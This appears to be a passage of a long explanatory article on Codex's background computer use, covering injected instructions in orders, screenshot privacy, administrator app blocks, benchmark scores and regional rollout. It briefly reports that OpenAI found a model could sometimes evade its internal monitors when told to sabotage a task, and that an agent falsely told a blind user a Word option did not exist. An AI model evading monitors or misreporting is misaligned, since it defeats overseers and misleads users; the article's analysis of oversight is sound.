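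The advice and the feature are compatible for some jobs. OpenAI lists running a narrow task in the background as a good use. If Codex is testing a budgeting app with invented data, the user can safely look away, because a wrong click would do little harm.

Users have to decide in advance which tasks are sensitive, and they can misjudge. Even summarising orders can be risky, because an order might contain an injected instruction. Marking invoices as paid might seem routine, so the user wouldn't think to watch. In both cases the user relies on Codex to notice that the task has become risky and ask.

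There seems to be no published study of how well people catch mistakes by an agent working in the background on their computer. The closest evidence comes from Collins, who found that ChatGPT checked in "to an almost irritating level" under the default permissions. He thought this removed much of the convenience but preferred it to the alternative. One journalist's test can't show whether people keep reading the prompts after the first week. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests may well approve the next one without reading it, especially while writing an email in another window.

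Critics draw different conclusions from this. Collins would let Codex use any app only for a specific job, with default permissions, and would turn the setting off afterward. He wouldn't combine it with full access, even on a computer with no personal data. Superalign argues that companies should assume a patient enough attacker will eventually get an agent to follow a malicious instruction.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends mandatory human approval for payments, use of credentials, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. It also recommends using ordinary program code to check every tool call against what the user has authorised. This would be safer than relying on the model to request approval, and it is practical for a plugin with a separate tool for payments. It is much harder for computer use, where the code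 may receive only a request to click a button called "Continue".

OpenAI relies partly on other models to supervise Codex. Auto-review can check commands and some browser actions. With Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring all external use involving tools for signs that the model was acting against its instructions. These checks help when nobody is at the desk, but they don't fully replace a person watching. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task, and that its written reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

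Another option is to run the agent on a separate Mac with little on it to damage. In *How can a local AI agent use MLX/Metal unattended on macOS*, a developer on Apple's forum couldn't tell whether Codex's sandbox or one of several macOS protections was blocking an unattended job. The developer was considering a separate Mac containing only replaceable project data. That would protect personal files, but not accounts the agent could still sign in to.

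### What happens to the screenshots

Codex has to process what is in an app's window to operate it. OpenAI tells users to assume that visible app content, web pages, screenshots and files opened in the app may become part of the task's context, the material the model works from. Each click can return a new screenshot, so a long session in an invoicing program could send OpenAI many pictures of customers' details.

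The user's ChatGPT data controls apply to this material, including the screenshots. A user who has already opted out of letting OpenAI use their chats to improve its models doesn't need a separate setting for computer use, but the screenshots still leave the Mac.

OpenAI says it doesn't keep a separate, complete record of what Codex does in the browser through the Chrome extension. It does store browser activity that becomes part of the thread, such as text Codex has read, screenshots and tool calls. These records could include most of a sensitive page.

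OpenWork leaves out standard password fields and masks them in screenshots if the app has marked them correctly. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention a similar protection.

Computer History is a separate feature that helps ChatGPT recall what the user was doing earlier in selected apps and websites. It is off by default, and administrators of business accounts must grant access before staff can turn it on.

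### What an administrator can block

According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, a company's administrator can turn off computer use or restrict it to particular apps. Staff can't override a block by approving the app themselves.

If the shop had 20 employees, its administrator could block every app by default and then allow only the invoicing program. Codex then couldn't follow an injected instruction to send the customer list through Mail, even if an employee clicked "Allow". The administrator could also stop staff from saving "Always allow" approvals, so Codex would have to keep asking for permission. Neither rule would prevent Codex from marking the wrong Martin's invoice as paid, because the rules don't distinguish between actions inside an app.

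Administrators can set more detailed rules for websites, such as allowing a site but blocking uploads to it. These rules belong to Browser Use, which covers the built-in browser and the Chrome extension. Computer use has its own list of apps, so a company that blocks a website for Codex should probably also block Chrome and Safari under computer use, or check that Codex can't reach the site by operating those browsers.

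The order of the policies also matters, because more than one can apply to the same person and an administrator can set a policy to stop the system from processing any below it. A special policy for the accounts team, placed above the company's general restrictions, could therefore accidentally exempt the team from them. OpenAI provides a preview of the result for an affected user.

Administrators can also prevent staff from enabling locked use on a Mac, but this doesn't turn it off for anyone who has already enabled it.

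## How well it works

Reviewers preferred background computer use to its rivals, although it was slower than a skilled person. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a success rate for the feature, so the best figures come from tests of similar models using other tools. The stronger agents finished most short tasks on a Mac, but fully completed only about a third of the longer jobs in a test that didn't use a Mac.

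### What reviewers and users found

Viticci worked with the feature all day in April. He wrote in MacStories that Codex was slower than a skilled person who knew an app well, but controlled Mac apps more precisely than the competing features from Anthropic and Perplexity.

His clearest comparison was the album request in Apple's Music app. Codex pressed Play, but Perplexity's Personal Computer, which controlled Music through AppleScript, couldn't.

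This was one attempt at one task, but it is informative because Viticci identified why it failed. An agent that depends on AppleScript will get stuck when a task needs something the app's scripting commands don't cover, and trying again won't help. The test doesn't show how often Codex gets stuck for other reasons. Viticci doesn't describe a similar test against Claude, so that part of his judgement is harder to check.

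He described three tasks: the album, the summary of three apps, and the shortcuts project, which was still running when he wrote. These tasks can show what Codex can do, but they are too few to show how reliably it does it. An agent that succeeds at 60% of tasks would still complete three unrelated tasks in a row about one time in five.

A week after the release, 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases Codex ‘Chronicle’ feature for enhancing context, here’s how it works* called Codex's background computer use "the best example of AI-driven computer use yet". In July, Ben’s Bites described the newer models in the app as "really good at Computer Use" and suggested trying GPT-5.6 Sol on a small task.

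The bug reports mostly concern the software around the agent, such as the service that kept launching new copies of itself, rather than wrong clicks. A commenter on Michael Tsai's *Codex for Almost Everything* (2026) wrote that they could quickly do any simple task themselves and wouldn't trust Codex with a complicated one. Even if Codex got the task right, they would have to check its work, "which defeats the purpose".

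This objection is stronger for tasks that take longer to check. If Codex copies 60 unpaid invoices into a spreadsheet, the shop's owner can compare the total with the one in the invoicing program, which is much quicker than copying them. If Codex answers 60 customers, the owner has to read all 60 replies. For some tasks, a failure is also useful. A developer quoted in the same post recommends asking Codex to work out how to do something in your app without any hints, because the places where it gets confused may confuse new users too.

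### What makes it fast or slow

How long a task takes depends mainly on how many times the model has to look and decide, how much it reads each time, and how fast it is.

Wang and colleagues measured the first two on a Mac. They gave GPT-5.4, running in Codex, 28 tasks in Clock, Safari, System Settings and Contacts. The model did them with Cua Driver and with the researchers' own tool, Hybrid Computer Use. Both tools gave it the accessibility tree as well as screenshots, but neither is OpenAI's plugin.

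| Average per task | Cua Driver | Hybrid Computer Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model responses | 52 | 40 |
| Tokens the model read | 3.6 million | 1.3 million |
| Time | 14 min 36 s | 9 min 5 s |
| Cost | $1.49 | $0.72 |

That is about 17 seconds per response with Cua Driver and 14 with Hybrid Computer Use. GPT-5.4 ran on a very high reasoning setting, so an ordinary user might wait less. But the researchers considered these tasks fairly easy for the model, and a person who knew the apps could probably do most of them in a minute or two.

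The token counts are so large because Codex sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If a 10,000-token description of a window arrives at step 5 of a 50-step task, the model may have to process it another 45 times, unless something trims the conversation first.

Hybrid Computer Use saves time partly by keeping these descriptions short. After an action, it normally returns only what changed. The model can also combine several actions in one request, such as ticking a checkbox, waiting for the tick to appear and pressing a button, which could take three separate requests with a simpler tool.

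The May version of OpenAI's plugin also saved a round by returning the window's new state after a click, but that gave the model more to read. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have measured the overall effect.

At launch, Viticci found that fast mode and GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark felt much faster than GPT-5.4, though he didn't time them. Spark can't process images, so it would struggle with a map, a drawing canvas or a row of unlabelled icons.

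In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) listed "faster computer use (powered by GPT‑5.6)" among the improvements to Codex, but neither it nor the release notes reproduced by 9to5Mac gave a figure for the speedup. The release notes announced that GPT-5.4 would retire on 23 July, which left two weeks to time the old and new models side by side in the app.

On 30 July, OpenAI said that a new fast mode in its API ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast, at twice the price. A computer-use task wouldn't speed up by that much, because the app and the network take time too. Suppose a click takes 15 seconds, 12 for the model and 3 for the page to load. With a model 2.5 times as fast, it would take about 8 seconds.

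In October, OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra to Codex and described the API version as fast and suited to "precise computer use". No one seems to have published timings of background computer use on a Mac.

### Hundreds of short tasks on a Mac

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a general test of this kind of work. The benchmark has 676 tasks in 25 apps, including Notes, Keynote and VS Code. The researchers started with 169 tasks and made four versions of each, with different wording and details. When the agent finishes, a script checks the state of the Mac, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

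GPT-5.4, one of the models Codex offered at launch, solved 58.4% of the tasks on a single attempt, using only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Over four attempts, it solved 79.9% at least once but only 36.7% every time, which leaves about 43% that it solved on some attempts but not others. Judging by the percentages, the four attempts appear to have been the four versions of each task. If so, some of the inconsistency may come from the changes in wording.

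The 36.7% may be more relevant for someone with a recurring job. A shop owner who asks for the same spreadsheet every month, in slightly different words, needs the request to work every time.

Later models did better. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-CUA*, report results for a model of that name from Alibaba's Qwen team, again using only screenshots:

| Model | Tasks solved on one attempt |
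|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.4% |

Qwen-CUA ran on 30 real Mac minis, whereas Fu and colleagues used virtual machines. Its score fell to 58.6% on the 140 tasks that involved more than one app. It got no credit for 12 tasks in the Clock app, although it appears in the recordings to have done them correctly. Counting those would raise its overall score to about 71%.

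Codex could do better than these figures, because it can also use the accessibility tree, commands and plugins. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.2% of the tasks from screenshots alone, but 73.7% in OpenClaw, an agent program that let it use commands, AppleScript and ready-made skills. The same change raised GPT-5.4's score only from 58.4% to 60.7%.

Extra tools can even make a model perform worse. On tasks that OpenClaw's skills didn't cover, GPT-5.4 did worse in OpenClaw than with screenshots alone. On another test, giving Qwen-CUA access to a command line cut its average number of turns from 64 to 49 but lowered the share of tasks it completed perfectly from 58.7% to 55.1%.

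Codex could also do worse, because the agents in these tests had the whole Mac to themselves. They could bring any window to the front and click in it normally, whereas Codex has to avoid interrupting the user, and some apps ignore clicks sent to background windows.

### A one-task difference

Wang and colleagues took their 28 Mac tasks from MacAgentBench. They left out tasks that an agent could finish with commands or AppleScript, since those would be a poor test of a tool for operating apps. GPT-5.4 completed 25 of the 28 with Hybrid Computer Use and 24 with Cua Driver.

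One tool succeeded on 25 of 28 tasks (89.3%) and the other on 24 (85.7%), a difference of a single task. If one task had gone the other way, the two tools would have tied or the gap would have doubled. With so few tasks, 25 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 73% to 96%, and 24 with about 69% to 94%.

The difference in cost is more convincing. Hybrid Computer Use cost $20.29 for all 28 tasks, while Cua Driver cost $41.72. Hybrid Computer Use also took fewer steps, used fewer tokens and finished faster. The researchers also ran a larger test on Windows, with 111 tasks, where Hybrid Computer Use scored 80.9% and Cua Driver 71.9%. Hybrid Computer Use may well be more successful in general, but the Mac result adds little evidence of that.

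The more useful finding for a Codex user is that GPT-5.4 completed more than 85% of the tasks with each tool. A good interface for reading and operating apps may therefore raise the model's success rate well above the 58.4% it achieved from screenshots, although the tasks in this test were different and probably easier, with a higher step limit.

OpenAI's plugin may not achieve the same results. All four apps come from Apple and probably provide better descriptions of their controls than the shop's old invoicing program does. The test also allowed both tools to bring windows to the front, so it didn't measure how well the agent could operate a Mac while someone else was using it.

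### Long jobs, with partial and full credit

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer tasks based on everyday and professional workflows. It reports two scores, and the difference between them is important.

One MacAgentBench task is to create a calendar and add three events, with one check for each of the four steps. An agent that creates the calendar but adds only two events gets 0.75 in partial credit and zero in full credit. On OSWorld 2.0, the partial score is the average credit across all tasks, and the full score is the share of tasks where the agent got everything right.

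Wang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, both at their highest reasoning settings:

| Model and tool | Partial credit | Full credit | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Hybrid Computer Use | 72.4% | 32.4% | $10.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Cua Driver | 68.8% | 31.5% | $10.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, Hybrid Computer Use | 72.1% | 35.2% | $22.67 |

Astra earned nearly three quarters of the available credit but fully completed only about a third of the tasks. Its two full-credit scores again differ by a single task, 35 against 34. Hybrid Computer Use was faster, at 38 minutes per task compared with 48, but this time it didn't save money.

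Which score matters more depends on the job. If Codex tests only nine of an app's ten screens, the developer can still use those nine results. But when it copies ten unpaid invoices into a spreadsheet and misses one, the spreadsheet still looks finished, and the owner has to find out what is missing.

Partial credit can also overstate an agent's ability. Some of MacAgentBench's checks give credit for leaving existing files alone, so two models that couldn't operate OpenClaw at all still earned 4.9% on the multi-app tasks.

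OpenAI has reported a partial score of 72.6% for Astra on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that can run offline. This is probably the closest OpenAI has come to publishing a success rate for the Mac feature, but the score only measures the model on part of a benchmark.

Models have improved quickly on this test. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, scored 47.5% for partial credit and 13.9% for full credit, according to Bai and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 62.7% and 27.3% in figures that Wang and colleagues collected. The tools and benchmark versions weren't all the same, so the scores are better evidence that models improved than of exactly how much. Codex is probably worth another try for anyone whose opinion of it dates from April.

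### Commands from real users

Benchmark tasks are usually clearer than what people ask for. For *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues collected 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave a computer-use agent on their own Windows PCs over three weeks. Like Codex, the agent received screenshots and a text description of the interface. It ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model.

The agent fully completed 52.5% of the commands. It partly completed another 34%, doing about two thirds of the necessary steps on average. The exact figures are out of date, but the pattern is probably still useful. The agent did well when the right control was visible or close by, and worse when it had to find one behind a menu or in another tab. In Microsoft Word, for example, it could choose narrow margins from a list. Custom margins required a separate dialog, and in one case the agent wrongly told the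 user that Word had no such option.

That kind of mistake is easier to miss than a wrong click, which leaves something to notice. A user who is told that an option doesn't exist may believe it, especially if they can't see the screen or are busy in another app.

Some participants also adapted to the agent by avoiding sensitive tasks such as banking, and some stopped asking for things that had failed before. The success rate therefore covers only the tasks they were still willing to request. Many happy Codex users will likewise be judging it only on the tasks they still give it.

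### Claude's background mode

On 2 September 2026, Anthropic gave Claude the same basic ability. Hall (2026) reports in *Anthropic upgrades Claude’s computer use to run in the background on Mac* that the feature works only on macOS and is available to Pro and Max subscribers. Hall thinks computer use is much less helpful when people have to give up their cursor, and notes that OpenAI had the feature first.

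AlternativeTo's *Claude can work in background windows on macOS desktops* (2026) describes a beta that needs macOS 15 or later and doesn't take over the user's pointer or keyboard. Claude asks permission for each app and turns to computer use when its connectors and browser tools aren't suitable. Codex works in broadly the same way.

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, which covers the command-line version of Claude Code, says that Claude can look at browsers through computer use but can't click or type in them. It would need Anthropic's Chrome extension for the checkout example, whereas Codex can operate Chrome with or without an extension. Claude is allowed to click in terminal apps, while Codex can't use them at all.

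The command-line version also shrinks every screenshot before the model sees it. A full-resolution screenshot from a 16-inch MacBook Pro keeps about a sixth of its pixels, and Anthropic advises users to enlarge text or controls that are too small for Claude to read. The lost detail is less of a problem for an agent that can read the names of controls from the accessibility tree.

It would make little sense for the background mode to hide the user's other apps, as the command-line version does. It is less clear whether the background mode is still limited to one session at a time. If it is, Codex has an advantage for people who want several agents working in different apps.

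There seems to be no published test comparing the two background modes. The OSWorld 2.0 results come closest, since Astra and Claude Opus 5 both used Hybrid Computer Use. Claude fully completed 38 tasks and Astra 35, too small a difference to conclude much from, but Claude took about three times as long and cost more than twice as much. These results compare the models, each in its own company's coding agent, rather than the software that OpenAI and Anthropic install on a Mac. The test didn't include Perplexity's agent.

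Viticci's judgement that Codex was more precise than Claude is also from April, more than four months before Claude could work in the background. Someone choosing between them now would learn more by giving both the same few tasks, several times each, in the apps they use.

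## How availability widened from April 2026

Computer use reached Windows six weeks after its release on the Mac, and Europe after two months. OpenAI told Europeans they would have to wait but didn't explain why. In July, the Codex app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, which made computer use available to many people who don't write software.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI released | Who still had to wait |
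|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Computer use on macOS | Windows users; the EEA, the UK and Switzerland |
| 29 May | Computer use on Windows | Enterprise accounts; the EEA, the UK and Switzerland |
| 11 June | Computer use on Windows for Enterprise accounts | The EEA, the UK and Switzerland |
| 16 June | Computer use on both systems in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland | Nobody on a Mac or Windows PC, as far as OpenAI's notes show |
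| 18 June | Record & Replay on macOS | Windows users; the EEA, the UK and Switzerland |
| 9 July | The new ChatGPT desktop app | Linux users |

### Who could use it in April

At launch, a user needed a Mac, the Codex desktop app and a ChatGPT account. People can also sign in to Codex with an API key and pay for usage separately from a ChatGPT plan, but OpenAI announced the update only for users signed in with ChatGPT.

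Windows users already had the Codex app, but this feature launched only on the Mac. MacStories attributed this to macOS's strong accessibility support, which Sky had also relied on. That is the writer's inference, but it fits the feature's history.

OpenAI's announcement promised computer use to EU and UK users "soon", but OpenAI excluded the whole EEA, the UK and Switzerland in its documentation. Developers in Norway or Switzerland who read only the announcement might have expected computer use to work.

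The same update included memory and context-aware suggestions, which OpenAI held back from Enterprise and Edu accounts everywhere and from all users in the EU and the UK. For computer use, the announcement mentioned only operating system and region limits. An employee in Chicago with an Enterprise account should therefore have had computer use in April but not memory, while a developer in Berlin with a personal account had neither.

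A later entry in OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) makes this less certain. It lists computer use for Enterprise users outside Europe as new in version 26.609, in June, without naming an operating system. If macOS was included, the employee in Chicago had waited almost two months. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe an update on 11 June as computer use for Windows on Enterprise plans. This narrower description is probably right, because it agrees with the April announcement. Version 26.609 also let companies control which Windows apps Codex could use, and OpenAI may have wanted those controls ready before offering computer use on Windows to Enterprise users.

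### Windows, then Europe

Computer use came to Windows on 29 May, but only in the foreground. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows* described it as a release for Windows 11. OpenAI didn't mention regions in the changelog entry, but its June release for Europe covered both macOS and Windows, so Europe had evidently been excluded on Windows too.

The European release came on 16 June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex can now watch you work once and repeat the task*. It covered the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, and came 61 days after the first Mac release and 18 days after the first Windows release.

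Europeans had to wait for the Chrome extension as well as control of desktop apps. Both arrived in the same rollout, more than five weeks after the extension's release elsewhere. The in-app browser couldn't yet handle sign-ins, so during the delay a shop owner in Paris had no built-in way to have Codex work on a supplier's password-protected website unless the supplier had a plugin.

The rollout also included the memories feature, which OpenAI left off by default in these regions. Chronicle, which builds memories from recent screen content, was available as an optional preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on macOS.

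### No stated reason for the delay

OpenAI gave no reason for the regional exclusion in its announcement, documentation or changelog. The closest explanation is in Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use, Memories, Chrome Extension*, which attributes the default setting for memories to "stricter regional privacy requirements". The article doesn't cite OpenAI for this, and it explains only why memories are off by default, not why memories or computer use arrived late.

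The same explanation may not apply to computer use, even though its screenshots can contain personal data. The order of the releases doesn't fit a simple rule that features that see more of the screen take longer. Chronicle reached Europe in the same rollout as computer use. Two days later, OpenAI withheld Record & Replay there, although it observes the user's work only during a recording that the user has approved.

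OpenAI has also delayed features that don't involve the user's screen. In July, it launched public publishing for ChatGPT Sites, the websites that ChatGPT builds and hosts, but not in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK. This suggests that OpenAI often releases new features in these regions later, whatever the features do. The reason is unclear, but any explanation would have to cover the UK and Switzerland, which are outside the EU.

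### Record & Replay remains the exception

According to OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, to make a skill this way, the user chooses "Record a skill" from the plugins screen, approves the recording, does the job once and stops recording. Codex then drafts instructions covering when to use the skill, what information it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result.

If the shop's owner records how to find the unpaid March invoices, in April they can start a new thread, ask Codex to use the resulting skill and give it the new month. Codex treats the skill as guidance, so it doesn't have to repeat the recorded clicks exactly and can work through computer use, browser actions or plugins.

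On 18 June, OpenAI announced Record & Replay, which needs computer use. Europeans had just received computer use, but OpenAI again excluded their regions from the new feature.

The exclusion seems to have lasted. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* still listed the EU, Switzerland and the UK as outside the "initial availability". That phrase could be left over from June, although OpenAI updated the same passage after the July merger to refer to the ChatGPT desktop app and did not remove the exclusion. OpenAI's Enterprise release notes up to late October don't appear to announce a European release either.

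OpenAI introduced Computer History to Enterprise customers outside Europe on 13 August, then announced its extension to Enterprise users in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK on 20 August. Notebookcheck reported the European exclusion on 15 August and its end on 20 August. If OpenAI had extended Record & Replay in the same way, it would probably have announced that too.

Europeans can probably get much of the benefit in other ways. For example, the owner could describe the monthly invoice job to Codex and have it save the steps as a skill. This would take more effort for a job that is easier to show than to explain, such as one with many small choices in an unfamiliar window.

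### The merger into ChatGPT

On 9 July, an ordinary update turned the Codex app into the new ChatGPT desktop app, which has three parts: Chat for questions, Work for longer tasks that produce things like documents and spreadsheets, and Codex for software development. Existing Codex projects and chats stayed in place. According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, existing Codex users could keep Codex as the opening view and keep its icon.

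People who used the older ChatGPT desktop app had to download the new one. The old app became ChatGPT Classic, which still gets new models and security fixes but not agent features such as Work and Codex. A Mac may have both apps installed, so someone who can't find computer use may have opened ChatGPT Classic.

After the merger, the plugin kept the name Computer Use, but in its guide for the new app, OpenAI describes ChatGPT, rather than Codex, as reading the screen, clicking and typing.

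A new user can install the plugin from Work and, under Settings > Computer use, choose which apps it may use. They have to keep "Work locally" selected for tasks that need the Mac's apps, because Work can also run on OpenAI's servers, where it can't access them.

The larger change was in the intended audience. In April, Sottiaux said the release was about developers, but in July OpenAI presented computer use as a tool for general work, including recurring jobs that involve steps on the user's computer. Later that month, it also let people control the computer by speaking to ChatGPT in Work or Codex.

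OpenAI said in July that more than 1 million people used Codex for work outside software development, roughly a fifth of its weekly users. In April, OpenAI had reported that half of users gave Codex tasks other than coding. The April share was probably much higher because it included programmers.

Many ChatGPT users disliked the new app at first. Priyadarshini (2026), in *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign*, reports that OpenAI responded by restoring conversation history, syncing chats across devices and making it easier to switch modes. In the layout introduced on 16 July, the user first chooses ChatGPT or Codex from a menu. Choosing ChatGPT brings up a second switch between Chat and Work. Codex kept its separate view and history. Instructions written in the first week after the merger may therefore send readers to the wrong place for computer use,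 although the feature remained in the app.

OpenAI put a built-in browser in the desktop app and scheduled the separate Atlas browser, the third part of the planned "super app", to stop working on 9 August.

### Who can use it now

In November 2026, OpenAI described Computer Use as a feature for desktop apps on macOS and Windows. Linux users can get the ChatGPT desktop app but not Computer Use. A preview of the Linux app came out on 11 August for recent versions of Ubuntu, Debian and Fedora, according to a forum post by sps (2026), *Codex in ChatGPT desktop app for Linux is now in preview*. Gerke (2026) reported in *Ohne "Computer Use"* that the preview lacked Computer Use.

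Codex is now part of every ChatGPT plan, including Free and the low-cost Go plan. In February, OpenAI included those two only "for a limited time" (*Introducing the Codex app*), but it now lists them without an end date. OpenAI opened the desktop version of Work to every plan in July, but Work on the web and on phones is limited to eligible paid plans.

OpenAI doesn't list a separate plan requirement for computer use, so free users can probably try it. They may reach their limit quickly, because usage limits vary by plan and long tasks use more of the allowance. If a user reaches the limit partway through a request, Codex can usually finish that turn, subject to fair-use limits.

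For people with a work account, access also depends on their employer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, administrators control local access to Work and to Codex separately, so an employee may have one without the other. Employees without access can request it in the app. Administrators can also use the computer-use control to disable the Apple Messages plugin, which reads and sends texts on a Mac.

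The new app's system requirements are harder to establish. In June, OpenAI's *Downloading the ChatGPT macOS app* listed macOS 14 and an Apple silicon chip (M1 or later). OpenAI's *Using the ChatGPT Windows app* listed Windows 10, version 17763 or higher. Both pages describe the older ChatGPT apps, but the new app grew out of the Codex app, so these minimums may not apply to it.

The Codex app may also run on Intel Macs, because OpenAI specifies Apple silicon for the Apple Messages plugin, which would be unnecessary if the whole app required it. The app also ran on Windows 10, where OpenAI fixed a display problem in June. But Thurrott mentioned only Windows 11 for computer use, so it's worth checking that the plugin works on Windows 10 before relying on it.
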